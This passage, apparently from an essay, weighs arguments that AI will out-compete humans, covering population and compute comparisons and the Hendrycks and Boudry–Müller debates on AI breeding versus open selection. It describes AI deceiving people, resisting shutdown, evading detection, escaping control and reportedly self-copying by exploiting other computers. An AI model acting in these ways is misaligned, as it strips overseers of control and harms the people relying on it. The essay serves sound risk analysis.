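Humans and AI systems are separate populations, and they are counted differently. Human populations grow when people have children, while a model lineage grows by gaining computing power. Calculating the human share of a combined total requires deciding how much computing power counts as one AI instance. Making that unit ten times smaller makes the AI population ten times larger, even if total computing power stays the same.

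Ecologists have the same trouble with separate species, and they usually deal with it by asking whether the growth of one species lowers the growth of the other. Grey squirrels, brought to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century, have replaced the native red squirrels in most of England and Wales. They eat much the same food and carry a virus that kills the reds. Herring also far outnumber red squirrels, but they haven't out-competed them, because the growth of the herring population doesn't lower that of the squirrels. A claim that AI will out-compete humans needs both a scale on which AI gains and a way in which that gain causes humans to lose something.

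### Hendrycks's comparison

Hendrycks ranks humans and AI under the heading "Human-AI Fitness Comparison". He begins with John Henry, the American folk hero who beat a steam drill at boring holes into a mountainside and then died of the strain. Machines of that period surpassed people only in strength and endurance. Hendrycks expects AI to surpass people at essentially any task, including creative and social ones, and gives several reasons.

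Humans and AI systems differ in speed. Microprocessors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a negotiation. But the speed of thought also depends on how many of these hardware or neural steps a thought takes. A chatbot that writes a hundred words a second is only about forty times faster than a person talking.

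Hendrycks also argues that software tends to far surpass people soon after it reaches their level at a task, as it did with the board game Go. He mentions image generation as another ability that seemed like science fiction a few years earlier, and there the gap has closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its *Data Insights* series that US adults recognised images from early versions of the Midjourney generator as AI-generated about 71 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time for models released since 2025, which is close to chance.

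His next reasons concern learning and teamwork. An AI could read every book on a subject within hours, remember nearly all of it and never need sleep. People can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AI systems could have thousands or even millions and so form far larger working groups. Larger groups may help less than this suggests. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could run into limits on how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

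These reasons are all about performance, and they could all be true of a system that leaves no descendants. Similarly, the best-educated human populations mostly don't have the most children.

Hendrycks's remaining reason does concern reproduction. A human pregnancy takes nine months, and the child then needs around twenty years of parenting and schooling and inherits only half of each parent's genome. An AI could copy itself perfectly and without limit. It could also rewrite its own code, adapting as much in hours as biological evolution might in hundreds of thousands of years. But AI could multiply this fast only if nothing held it back, and fitness depends on how many offspring survive. A female cod releases millions of eggs in a season, yet the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed in the early 1990s. Copies of a model need chips to run on, and chips are in limited supply.

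Adapting faster doesn't guarantee that one group will out-compete another either. In a laboratory, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every twenty minutes, which would give it almost 800,000 generations in thirty years. Bacteria adapt to new antibiotics far faster than people adapt genetically to anything, and they have killed a great many people, but they have not displaced humanity.

Hendrycks connects performance with fitness by describing automation as an indicator that natural selection favours AI over humans. This makes good sense within a workplace. Suppose that 100 people answer a company's telephones, and a year later 60 people and 40 AI agents do. Humans and AI now belong to one population, the holders of those jobs, and we can count them in the same unit. AI is the fitter type in that population because its share has grown.

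The 40 people who left are still alive, though, and may have more or fewer children than they otherwise would have. Job insecurity does discourage some people from having children, so automation could reduce births, but that link needs separate evidence. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos, one in five US workers said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. The survey measures changes in who does the work, not changes in births. A population could lose all its jobs to machines and still grow if it had another way to support itself.

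Hendrycks could reply that his definition of fitness covers adoption and imitation as well as births. But if imitation of Chrome added to Chrome's fitness, imitation of people should add to human fitness too. Language models learn from an immense amount of human writing and pass much of it on, so by this standard human ideas are spreading faster than ever.

There is still a strong case that AI will become more capable than people, and an argument about power. Hendrycks points out that tigers and gorillas are physically stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends entirely on human decisions because humans are more intelligent. Intelligence mattered in this case because people used it to take land and hunt. Whether AI would gain anything comparable depends on what one measures.

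### Counting heads

DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites a United Nations figure of 8.25 billion people for October 2025. There is no equivalent figure for AI, because the number of agents depends on which model they run on. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open models. That would be between one agent for every 250 people and one for every 48 with frontier models, or something like one per person with efficient open models.

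Another method measures computing power in human brains. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. In October 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power for 10²⁵ operations a day, equivalent to roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reports this figure, but its own estimate is about 500 times higher.

Even estimates of the human population vary. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put it at 8.2 billion in July 2026, slightly below the UN's figure for nine months earlier. But people agree on what counts as one person, whereas two careful estimates of the number of AI "workers" can differ by a factor of hundreds.

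### Growth per year and per generation

Comparing growth rates avoids most of this problem. If an AI instance needs fifty chips instead of one, the AI population is fifty times smaller every year but grows by the same percentage.

According to the UN data, the human population grew by 69 million, or 0.8 per cent, in the year to October 2025. Annual growth peaked at over 2 per cent in 1963 and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*).

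The closest thing to a census of AI is an estimate of how many chips companies have bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is based on how many eight-bit calculations each chip can perform per second at its peak, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates include chips that are not yet installed and chips that have been retired. Most have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

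Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative AI chip sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Around 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or around 12 million if it takes six. The stock tripled during 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and now doubles every nine months.

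Comparing 0.8 per cent a year with 160 per cent a year is easy. Rates per generation need converting first, and Lo and Zhao do this by multiplying the AI rate by M, the number of AI generations in one human generation. The AI population outgrows the human one if

M × (AI growth rate per AI generation) > (human growth rate per human generation)

Both rates are logarithms of growth factors, so multiplying by M does the same job as compounding the growth M times.

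If a human generation lasts thirty years and an AI generation lasts three months, M is 120. At 0.8 per cent a year, the human population multiplies by 1.27 in one human generation. At 2.6-fold a year, AI computing power multiplies by 2.6 to the power of one quarter in one AI generation, which is also 1.27. The two populations therefore happen to grow equally fast per generation, both at a rate of 0.239. But 120 AI generations pass during one human generation, so the human rate of 0.239 should be compared with an AI rate of 120 × 0.239, or 28.7, which corresponds to a growth factor of 2.8 trillion.

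If we assume AI generations of a year instead, M falls to 30 and the growth rate per AI generation rises to 0.956, so the product is again 28.7. The length of an AI generation makes no difference as long as the rate comes from the same yearly data. It matters a great deal when someone assumes a rate per generation, because the same small advantage compounds 120 times with three-month generations and 30 times with one-year generations.

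The 2.8 trillion figure is not a forecast. Starting from 16 million H100-equivalents, growth by that factor would produce more than five billion of them for every person now alive, so the trend will break long before a human generation has passed. But the comparison would still favour AI after a very large slowdown. With M at 120, an AI population needs to grow by only 0.2 per cent per AI generation to keep pace with today's human population growth.

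A large M alone doesn't make a population grow. The number of bacteria in the soil stays roughly constant over the long run, so their growth rate is about zero, and multiplying it by 800,000 leaves it at about zero.

The human growth rate will probably fall further. Much of today's 0.8 per cent is momentum from earlier births, and current fertility implies growth of at most 7 per cent per generation, or about 0.2 per cent a year. The US Census Bureau projects that the population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092 and then decline. After that, an AI population could increase relative to the human population even if its own size stayed constant.

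The AI figure also has a problem, because Lo and Zhao state their condition for the rate at which AI would grow without human help. The 2.6-fold growth of 2026 happened because people ordered chips, built data centres and paid for the electricity. If they stopped, the stock would shrink as chips wore out, so today's rate without human help is below zero and the condition fails.

Growth rates also depend on the unit if the unit changes over time. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because the same amount of computing now supports more agent work. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in computing power. AI is growing far faster than humans on all these measures, but projecting them forward gives very different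 dates.

### Energy, income and control

Competing species often compete for energy, so energy use is one possible common scale. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 825 gigawatts for the whole population. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment roughly double that. By this count, humans still use about forty times as much power as AI systems.

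AI growth also looks slower when measured by energy than by computing power, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI's data-centre power capacity tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled.

It is hard to say where human energy use ends, though. People use far more energy in cars, boilers and factories than in their bodies, and counting it makes the human lead much larger. The electricity in a data centre is arguably part of the same total. When a student asks a chatbot to explain a theorem, we could say that the AI used the energy or that the student used it through a machine, as when boiling a kettle. Both descriptions are reasonable, but including the electricity in both totals would count it twice.

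Epoch AI reports that annualized revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Hardly any household's or country's income has ever grown that fast, but this money belongs to the company, not to Claude.

A better candidate for a model's own income is what its owner spends on running it and training its successors. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI expects industry-wide investment in chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. By this measure, AI is small but growing quickly. But every dollar of that spending is also somebody's wage, profit or rent, so AI's "income" can rise without reducing anyone else's.

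Control over decisions comes closest to what worries most writers, but it has no agreed unit. A workable definition is that someone controls a decision if a change in what they want would change the outcome. Suppose an AI system approves or rejects 10,000 loan applications a day at a bank, under rules that a manager can rewrite. The manager still controls these decisions, although the AI makes all of them. If the staff later forget how the rules work, and the bank cannot lend without the system, the manager may have lost control even though the AI makes the same number of decisions as before.

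Hendrycks imagines a gradual version of this, in which staff check an AI's work carefully at first and stop after months or years without needing to correct anything. Later the company gives its AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The number of delegated decisions would rise steadily, but nobody could tell from that number when the company had lost the ability to take them back. The company would have to try reversing the delegation to find out whether it still could.

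### Chickens and wheat

About 27 billion chickens are alive at any moment, more than three for every person. Their number has more than doubled since 1990, while the human population has grown by about half. Judged by headcount or growth, chickens are out-competing people.

People, however, make nearly every decision about how chickens reproduce. Meat chickens are among the most numerous kinds of bird that have ever lived, but they usually die at about six weeks, months before they could breed. A few breeding companies control the parent flocks that produce them. If people stopped eating chicken, the companies would stop hatching chicks, and most of the meat birds would be gone within two months.

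Wheat is a similar case. It covers roughly 220 million hectares, and at 200 plants per square metre, that is more than 400 trillion plants. The ear of wild wheat breaks apart when ripe and scatters its grain. Early farmers brought home and resowed mainly the ears that held together, so modern wheat keeps its grain until somebody threshes it, and it spreads very poorly without a farmer. Wheat has gained a great deal of land, but farmers can still sow maize next spring instead, and wheat has no way to prevent that. This counts against some popular histories, which describe wheat as having domesticated the people who cleared forests and carried water for it.

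Here is how AI and chickens compare with people on all five scales:

| Scale | AI systems compared with people in 2026 | Chickens compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Far behind or roughly level, depending on the model | Ahead, three to one |
| Growth per year | Far ahead | Ahead since 1990 |
| Energy | Behind, about one to forty | Behind |
| Income | None of their own | None |
| Control over decisions | Many decisions, which people can mostly take back | None |

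Chickens lead in numbers and growth but have lost on everything else people care about. A species can therefore be numerous while depending completely on another species' plans. A useful test is to ask whether a population would hold up if the other side no longer wanted it. Chickens and wheat would decline steeply. Rats have stayed abundant despite centuries of human efforts to reduce their numbers, which is much better evidence of success.

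Today's AI systems are more like chickens than rats in this respect, because companies decide how many chips to buy and which models to run on them. Humans could also end up in the chickens' position. If AI systems fed and housed 50 billion people in comfort while deciding how many were born, where they lived and what they did, the human population would be at a record high, but few people would call this a human victory.

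### Four meanings of out-competing

Someone who predicts that AI will out-compete humans may mean any of four things. Let H be the number of people and A the number of AI instances.

- The human share falls when H/(H + A) falls. This happens whenever the AI population grows faster than the human one, even if no person is any worse off.
- Human numbers fall when H falls. This counts as out-competing only to the extent that H would have been higher without the growth of the AI population.
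- Humans lose control over resources when there is less land, energy, money and computing power that they could put to another use against the wishes of AI systems. The loss is complete when what is left could not keep them alive.
- Humans become extinct when H reaches zero.

Humans would lose control if they went extinct, but a fall in their share does not by itself cause any of the other outcomes. If 8 billion people increase by 0.5 per cent a year and 16 million AI instances increase by 20 per cent a year, the human share of the combined total falls even though the number of people grows.

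| Year | People | AI instances | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 billion | 16 million | 99.8% |
| 25 | 9.1 billion | 1.5 billion | 86% |
| 50 | 10.3 billion | 146 billion | 6.6% |
| 100 | 13.2 billion | 1,325 trillion | 0.001% |

The human share tends to zero even though the number of people grows every year. The ratio of AI instances to people grows by a factor of 1.2/1.005, or about 1.19, each year, and it would grow without limit at any AI growth rate above 0.5 per cent. Counting AI in smaller units would make the share fall sooner, and larger units would delay the fall without preventing it. The share doesn't measure how well these 13 billion people are doing, which depends on what the AI instances take from them.

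A falling human population is more serious, but it can have causes other than AI. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's model projects that the world's population will peak in 2056, based on fertility trends that began long before chatbots. A smaller population in 2070 would therefore not show that AI had displaced people, unless we also knew how large the population would have been without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population always grows without AI, so in their model any decline is due to AI.

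A population can lose control while growing, as with the imagined 50 billion, or keep control while shrinking. For example, a country whose population halves because families are small keeps all its land and has twice as much per person.

Writers in this debate have different outcomes in mind. Hendrycks's title, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", suggests a falling share for humans, but his argument leads to humanity losing control of its future, and his comparison with tigers and gorillas fits that outcome too. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lo and Zhao, also describe a loss of control, in which growing reliance on AI may gradually erode human influence. Butler predicted a loss of control as well, with people living on under the machines as well-treated domestic animals. Yudkowsky and Soares mean extinction, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone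 Dies*, makes plain.

Lo and Zhao give the most exact definitions. Human elimination means that the human population tends to zero, and coexistence means that both populations grow without limit. Their definition of coexistence allows a human share as small as the one in year 100 above. They also distinguish the human share from the size of the human population. In one of their results, the ratio of AI to humans grows without limit, but they need a further condition to prove that the human population tends to zero. In the mathematics, a population can shrink forever without reaching zero, whereas a real one would die out once only a few scattered people were left.

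Harris's theory of self-designing programs does not address any of the four outcomes, because it ranks AI programs only against one another. A program can out-compete other programs whether the number of humans rises, falls or stays the same.

Some of the best-known predictions leave it unclear whether humans would die out or only lose their rank. Hendrycks quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as saying that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", which is a claim about rank and could be true even if the human population stayed large and comfortable. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who finds it conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Hinton could mean that people will die out, or that they will live on while other minds do the most advanced thinking.

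## Whether AI systems are bred or naturally selected

Hendrycks expects humanity to lose control of its future, but greater ability on the part of AI would not be enough to cause this. If very capable systems reliably did what people asked, people would still be in charge. Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to think that AI systems will act against human interests, and he finds it in natural selection. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

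1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries leaves people little real choice about which AI systems spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the special circumstances in which it favours altruism do not hold between AI systems and humans.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish towards humans.

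By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. This requires no malice or intention. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. He also calls an AI selfish if it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no concept of a person. Other examples are a chatbot that pleads with its user not to turn it off, whether or not it is sentient, and an AI that helps other AI systems but not humans.

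This broad definition of selfishness makes the third premise easier to defend. Selection favours whatever helps something to spread, so almost by definition it favours behaviour that spreads a system's information. Even a popular washing machine that put laundresses out of work would count as selfish. The premise is alarming because the spread comes at the expense of others, and Hendrycks has to show that AI systems that harm people will spread further than harmless ones.

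He does this partly by comparing instructions. Suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law, while a rival tells its own AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it can do everything the first can, plus a few more profitable things. Other companies will tend to copy the more profitable system. Similarly, an AI that people can easily switch off is less likely to last than one that a business cannot run without.

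Hendrycks considers whether the causes of altruism in nature would also lead AI systems to protect people. Animals help those who may return the favour, but he thinks humans would have little to offer far more capable systems, much as ravens have little to offer humans. Animals also help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperative groups can outdo uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to make AI systems help one another and, if anything, to turn them against people.

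Hendrycks supports the second premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Modern systems learn their own methods and perform far better, but even their developers do not fully understand them. According to Hendrycks, developers gave up this transparency because they were competing to build the most impressive models. This is fair evidence that competition can override a safety property people value, but it isn't evidence of selfishness, because a system can be hard to understand and still follow instructions.

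### Useful to whom?

People use and copy AI systems because they find them useful. If usefulness is what makes a system spread, selection should produce ever more helpful systems. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted by Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, expects that a system failing to do what we want would be "severely unfit and soon die out".

Hendrycks lists usefulness first among the traits likely to help an AI spread, and merely appearing useful second. People who rate an AI's answers during training can reward only what they believe to be true, so a system that repeats their mistakes may score better than one that corrects them. An AI can also serve its owner very well while harming customers, rivals or the public, for example by breaking the law without getting caught. Usefulness is therefore most reassuring when the people who choose a system can see the harm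 it does and have to bear it themselves.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that very little follows from this. They rely on Darwinian spaces, an idea the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith developed in a 2009 book. Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population in an imaginary space whose dimensions measure the different ways it can resemble the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Bacteria evolving drug resistance are close to those cases, while empires that grow and shrink without clearly reproducing are much further away.

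Here is roughly where AI systems stand on six of these dimensions:

| Dimension | Clearest Darwinian cases | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for weights, so changes come from developers |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Often fatal in Hintze's self-copying programs |
| Division of labour in reproduction | Special cells produce the offspring | Developers copy the weights file, and running instances usually leave nothing behind |
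| Causes of success | Mostly inherited traits | Traits, but also the owner's money and customers |
| Path of inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and much older systems |
| Direction of selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Inheritance from rivals weakens selection between lineages. If a company invents a better training method and its rivals all adopt it within a month, the company's models gain little lasting advantage. But Boudry and Friederich think the direction of selection matters most, and they compare AI systems with domesticated animals.

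Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so most house cats are only partly domesticated because they choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case. In many breeds, people have selected for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive animals or prevented them from breeding. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced animals that are close to the opposite of selfish. According to Boudry and Friederich, people control the reproduction of AI systems in the same way. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

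One criticism of Hendrycks's argument is that it uses "natural selection" in two senses. On this reading, his first premise needs only a minimal sense that includes dog breeding, but his third premise is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful for AI. People who select AI systems face competition themselves, so they mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. A wheat farmer chooses which seed to plant, but if any variety except the highest-yielding one would bankrupt the farm, anyone else running it would have to make the same choice. Hendrycks therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection already.

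Boudry and Friederich reply that a competitive market can select for safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics expected competition to make it more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes or reactors because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well.

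Air crashes also differ from many AI harms in that they are public and kill the airline's own customers. A pricing system that secretly helps its owner cheat strangers might never be discovered, and could increase profits for years. The history of aviation therefore shows that competition can improve safety when accidents cost the seller money, but it is weak evidence about harms that don't.

Boudry and Friederich do not think a domesticated AI is necessarily safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred dogs for fighting. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would follow if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. Even then, they think, very intelligent systems might avoid blind selection by planning their own evolution. But planning would not end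 competition between lineages. If two lineages both design their own successors, the one whose successors obtain more computing power will make up a growing share of the total, whatever its designers intended.

### Why breeding might fail

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. The paper is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In its breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment while human control erodes. According to *The evolution of AI*, Open Forum's summary of the paper, the three researchers think breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely.

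They doubt, however, that such control would last, because of the trait AI developers select for. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which doesn't help the animals escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI developers will probably select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control.

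The Price equation shows how AI systems could become less obedient without anyone wanting it. Suppose a company has four models. Two are highly capable and obey 90 per cent of orders to stop, while the other two are less capable and obey 98 per cent, so the average is 94 per cent. The company builds three successors from each of the more capable models and one from each of the others, and all successors behave like their parents. Six of the eight successors obey 90 per cent of orders to stop and two obey 98 per cent, so the average falls to 92 per cent. The company selected for capability, but obedience fell because the more capable models were less obedient.

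If the more capable models had also been the more obedient ones, breeding for capability would have raised obedience too. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that capability and obedience do not have to conflict. Developers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass grandmasters but are no harder to control. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who says that newer AI models score better on tests of alignment with human intentions.

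The chess example is weaker than the test scores, because a chess program's skill is confined to the board. An AI agent that gets better at writing software and persuading people is gaining skills that would help it escape control. Boudry would answer that being able to escape isn't the same as wanting to. He thinks a desire for dominance has to be programmed in or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. Some researchers argue that it has another source, called instrumental convergence: a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off, since that would prevent it from achieving the goal. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument outside the scope of their paper, and Boudry considers it weak and speculative, but it does not depend on natural selection.

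Müller and colleagues' second reason for doubting that breeding would last is that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, ten of a million self-copying programs on the internet might be unusually hard to detect. A clean-up that deleted 99.9 per cent of the ordinary programs but only half of the hard-to-detect ones would leave about 1,000 ordinary programs and 5 hard-to-detect ones. If the survivors then multiplied a thousandfold, there would be about a million ordinary programs and 5,000 hard-to-detect ones. A second clean-up like the first would leave about 1,000 and 2,500, so most of the remaining programs would be hard to detect.

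This happens only if some programs already differ, or later come to differ, in how easy they are to find. But Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI to gain new traits quickly, through learning and design as well as chance. According to Open Forum, they suggest that a language model could predict which functions it needed to survive, then find code for them and add it to itself. They recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

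A system also would not need superior intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Müller and colleagues therefore think the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence, the level at which AI matches people at all cognitive tasks.

Loss of control has biological precedents. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants become feral, reports that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have re-established themselves there. They do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. An AI that escaped after years of training for helpfulness might likewise remain fairly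 docile at first, but its original training would matter less the longer it reproduced under open selection.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry, who argued that AI systems were still domesticated, and a reply by the three authors. The commentary condenses the argument of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Boudry answered the reply in a further essay. Both sides agree that AI systems evolving in the wild would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close this is.

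Part of the disagreement is about whether selection by many separate people and companies still counts as breeding. Müller and colleagues observed in their original paper that when companies publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them. Even if the company selected for docility, online platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to attack computers. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that animal and plant breeding has always been decentralised. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate decisions of thousands of people, many of whom had no long-term plan. People who want different things also breed in different directions, which should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish in the same way. He compares harmful AI with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive.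 The harm is real, but it results from people deliberately seeking profit.

Unlike dog breeds, which can be kept in separate kennels, self-copying AI systems would share the same computers. A single variety bred for spreading might therefore be enough to cause trouble, even if others were bred for different traits. Boudry is right that this variety would have a human breeder at first, but that person would remain its breeder only while able to stop it.

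Even among animals, human control may not clearly separate breeding from natural selection. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species emerged from more varied relationships than the usual assumption of human control allows, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from other populations. If so, there may be no single point at which AI systems pass from breeding to open selection.

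In a related dispute, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to evaluate them "phenotypically", that is, by outward behaviour alone. Rare but catastrophic failures are hard to find this way. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but if customers then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

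Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting AI systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work is a risk, but says it is not a new one. Breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich mention that potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous varieties. Those breeders coped, but a poisonous potato harms only those who eat it, and it cannot behave differently during testing, as a capable AI might. The history of breeding is therefore less reassuring than Boudry suggests.

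In their original paper, Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already show "deceptive competence" despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry explains the examples as storytelling. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of lies and threats, so they produce lies and threats when a situation seems to call for them. In biology, he argues, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes is less likely to be eaten, so its genes become more common. He believes that a language model in use gains no comparable benefit, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. If anything, deceptive models spread less, because their developers notice the behaviour and train it away.

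The reply argues that the origin of deception hardly matters. Whether deception evolved or came from training, it gives an AI leverage over people, which could help the AI gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variations. That could allow uncontrolled evolution. The reply adds that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have done so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though it acknowledges that evolution did not cause this.

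Someone defrauded by an AI would have no reason to care whether the system had a stake in the outcome, so Boudry's point matters mainly for predicting how AI systems will develop. Here he is too quick to rule out a feedback loop. He himself describes current models as sycophantic because people reward them for pleasing their users. If users prefer flattering answers, and developers train the next model on those preferences, mild deception helps a lineage of models spread. Developers can train against this deception, as Boudry says, but only where they detect it.

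Müller and colleagues also asked in April whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accepted his point about the virus but said he had misunderstood the comparison. They meant that the ways new diseases can pass from animals to humans were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts this too. A ban on markets selling exotic animals would have reduced the risk without removing it, and before 2020 many epidemiologists thought influenza was a more likely cause of the next pandemic. If feral AI is equally hard to foresee, guarding against known dangers will not be enough, though it would still be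 worthwhile.

Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in their reply. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Müller and colleagues conclude that policy should address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also kill people. His examples are opposition to nuclear energy, which prolonged the use of coal and other polluting fuels, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots.

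These examples count against planning for the worst case regardless of cost, but less against the Rio wording, which asks only for cost-effective measures. The two sides are closer in practice, since Boudry endorses the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice, but thinks security experts with well-behaved AI systems could contain them.

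### Competition without drives

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more general reason to think that AI systems will not compete with people. He argues that living things have values because they must constantly rebuild themselves. An animal that fails to find water dies, and animals have evolved thirst, which makes them look for water in time. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they select against a harmful action before natural selection does. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry.

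A language model does not have to maintain itself in this way. It produces text for people, and its goals come from their requests. Heylighen therefore concludes that such models lack any inner drive for self-preservation, dominance or competition over resources. He also rejects instrumental convergence. Working out what would best serve a goal in the real world would mean considering far more possibilities than any computer could handle, so he thinks any workable intelligence needs values that direct its attention to what matters. Language models pick up such values, along with knowledge, from human writing.

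This is a reasonable description of a chatbot that waits for questions. It applies less well to an agent told to keep a business running for months, because that task gives the agent reasons to secure money and computing power. Human writing is also an uncertain source of good values, as Boudry's explanation of deceptive answers shows.

A population can compete without drives. A virus has none, and neither does the liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. Heylighen himself attributes drives to natural selection, so their absence from today's models is good evidence that those models did not evolve under open selection. But we can't infer from it what a population of self-copying systems would be like after many generations of such selection.

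### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

If the danger lies in a change from breeding to open selection, regulators need some way to detect that change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they check AI systems for five properties:

- The system can start new instances or copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
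- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Some versions do better than others, for example in tests, in the market or at avoiding deletion.
- The system has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

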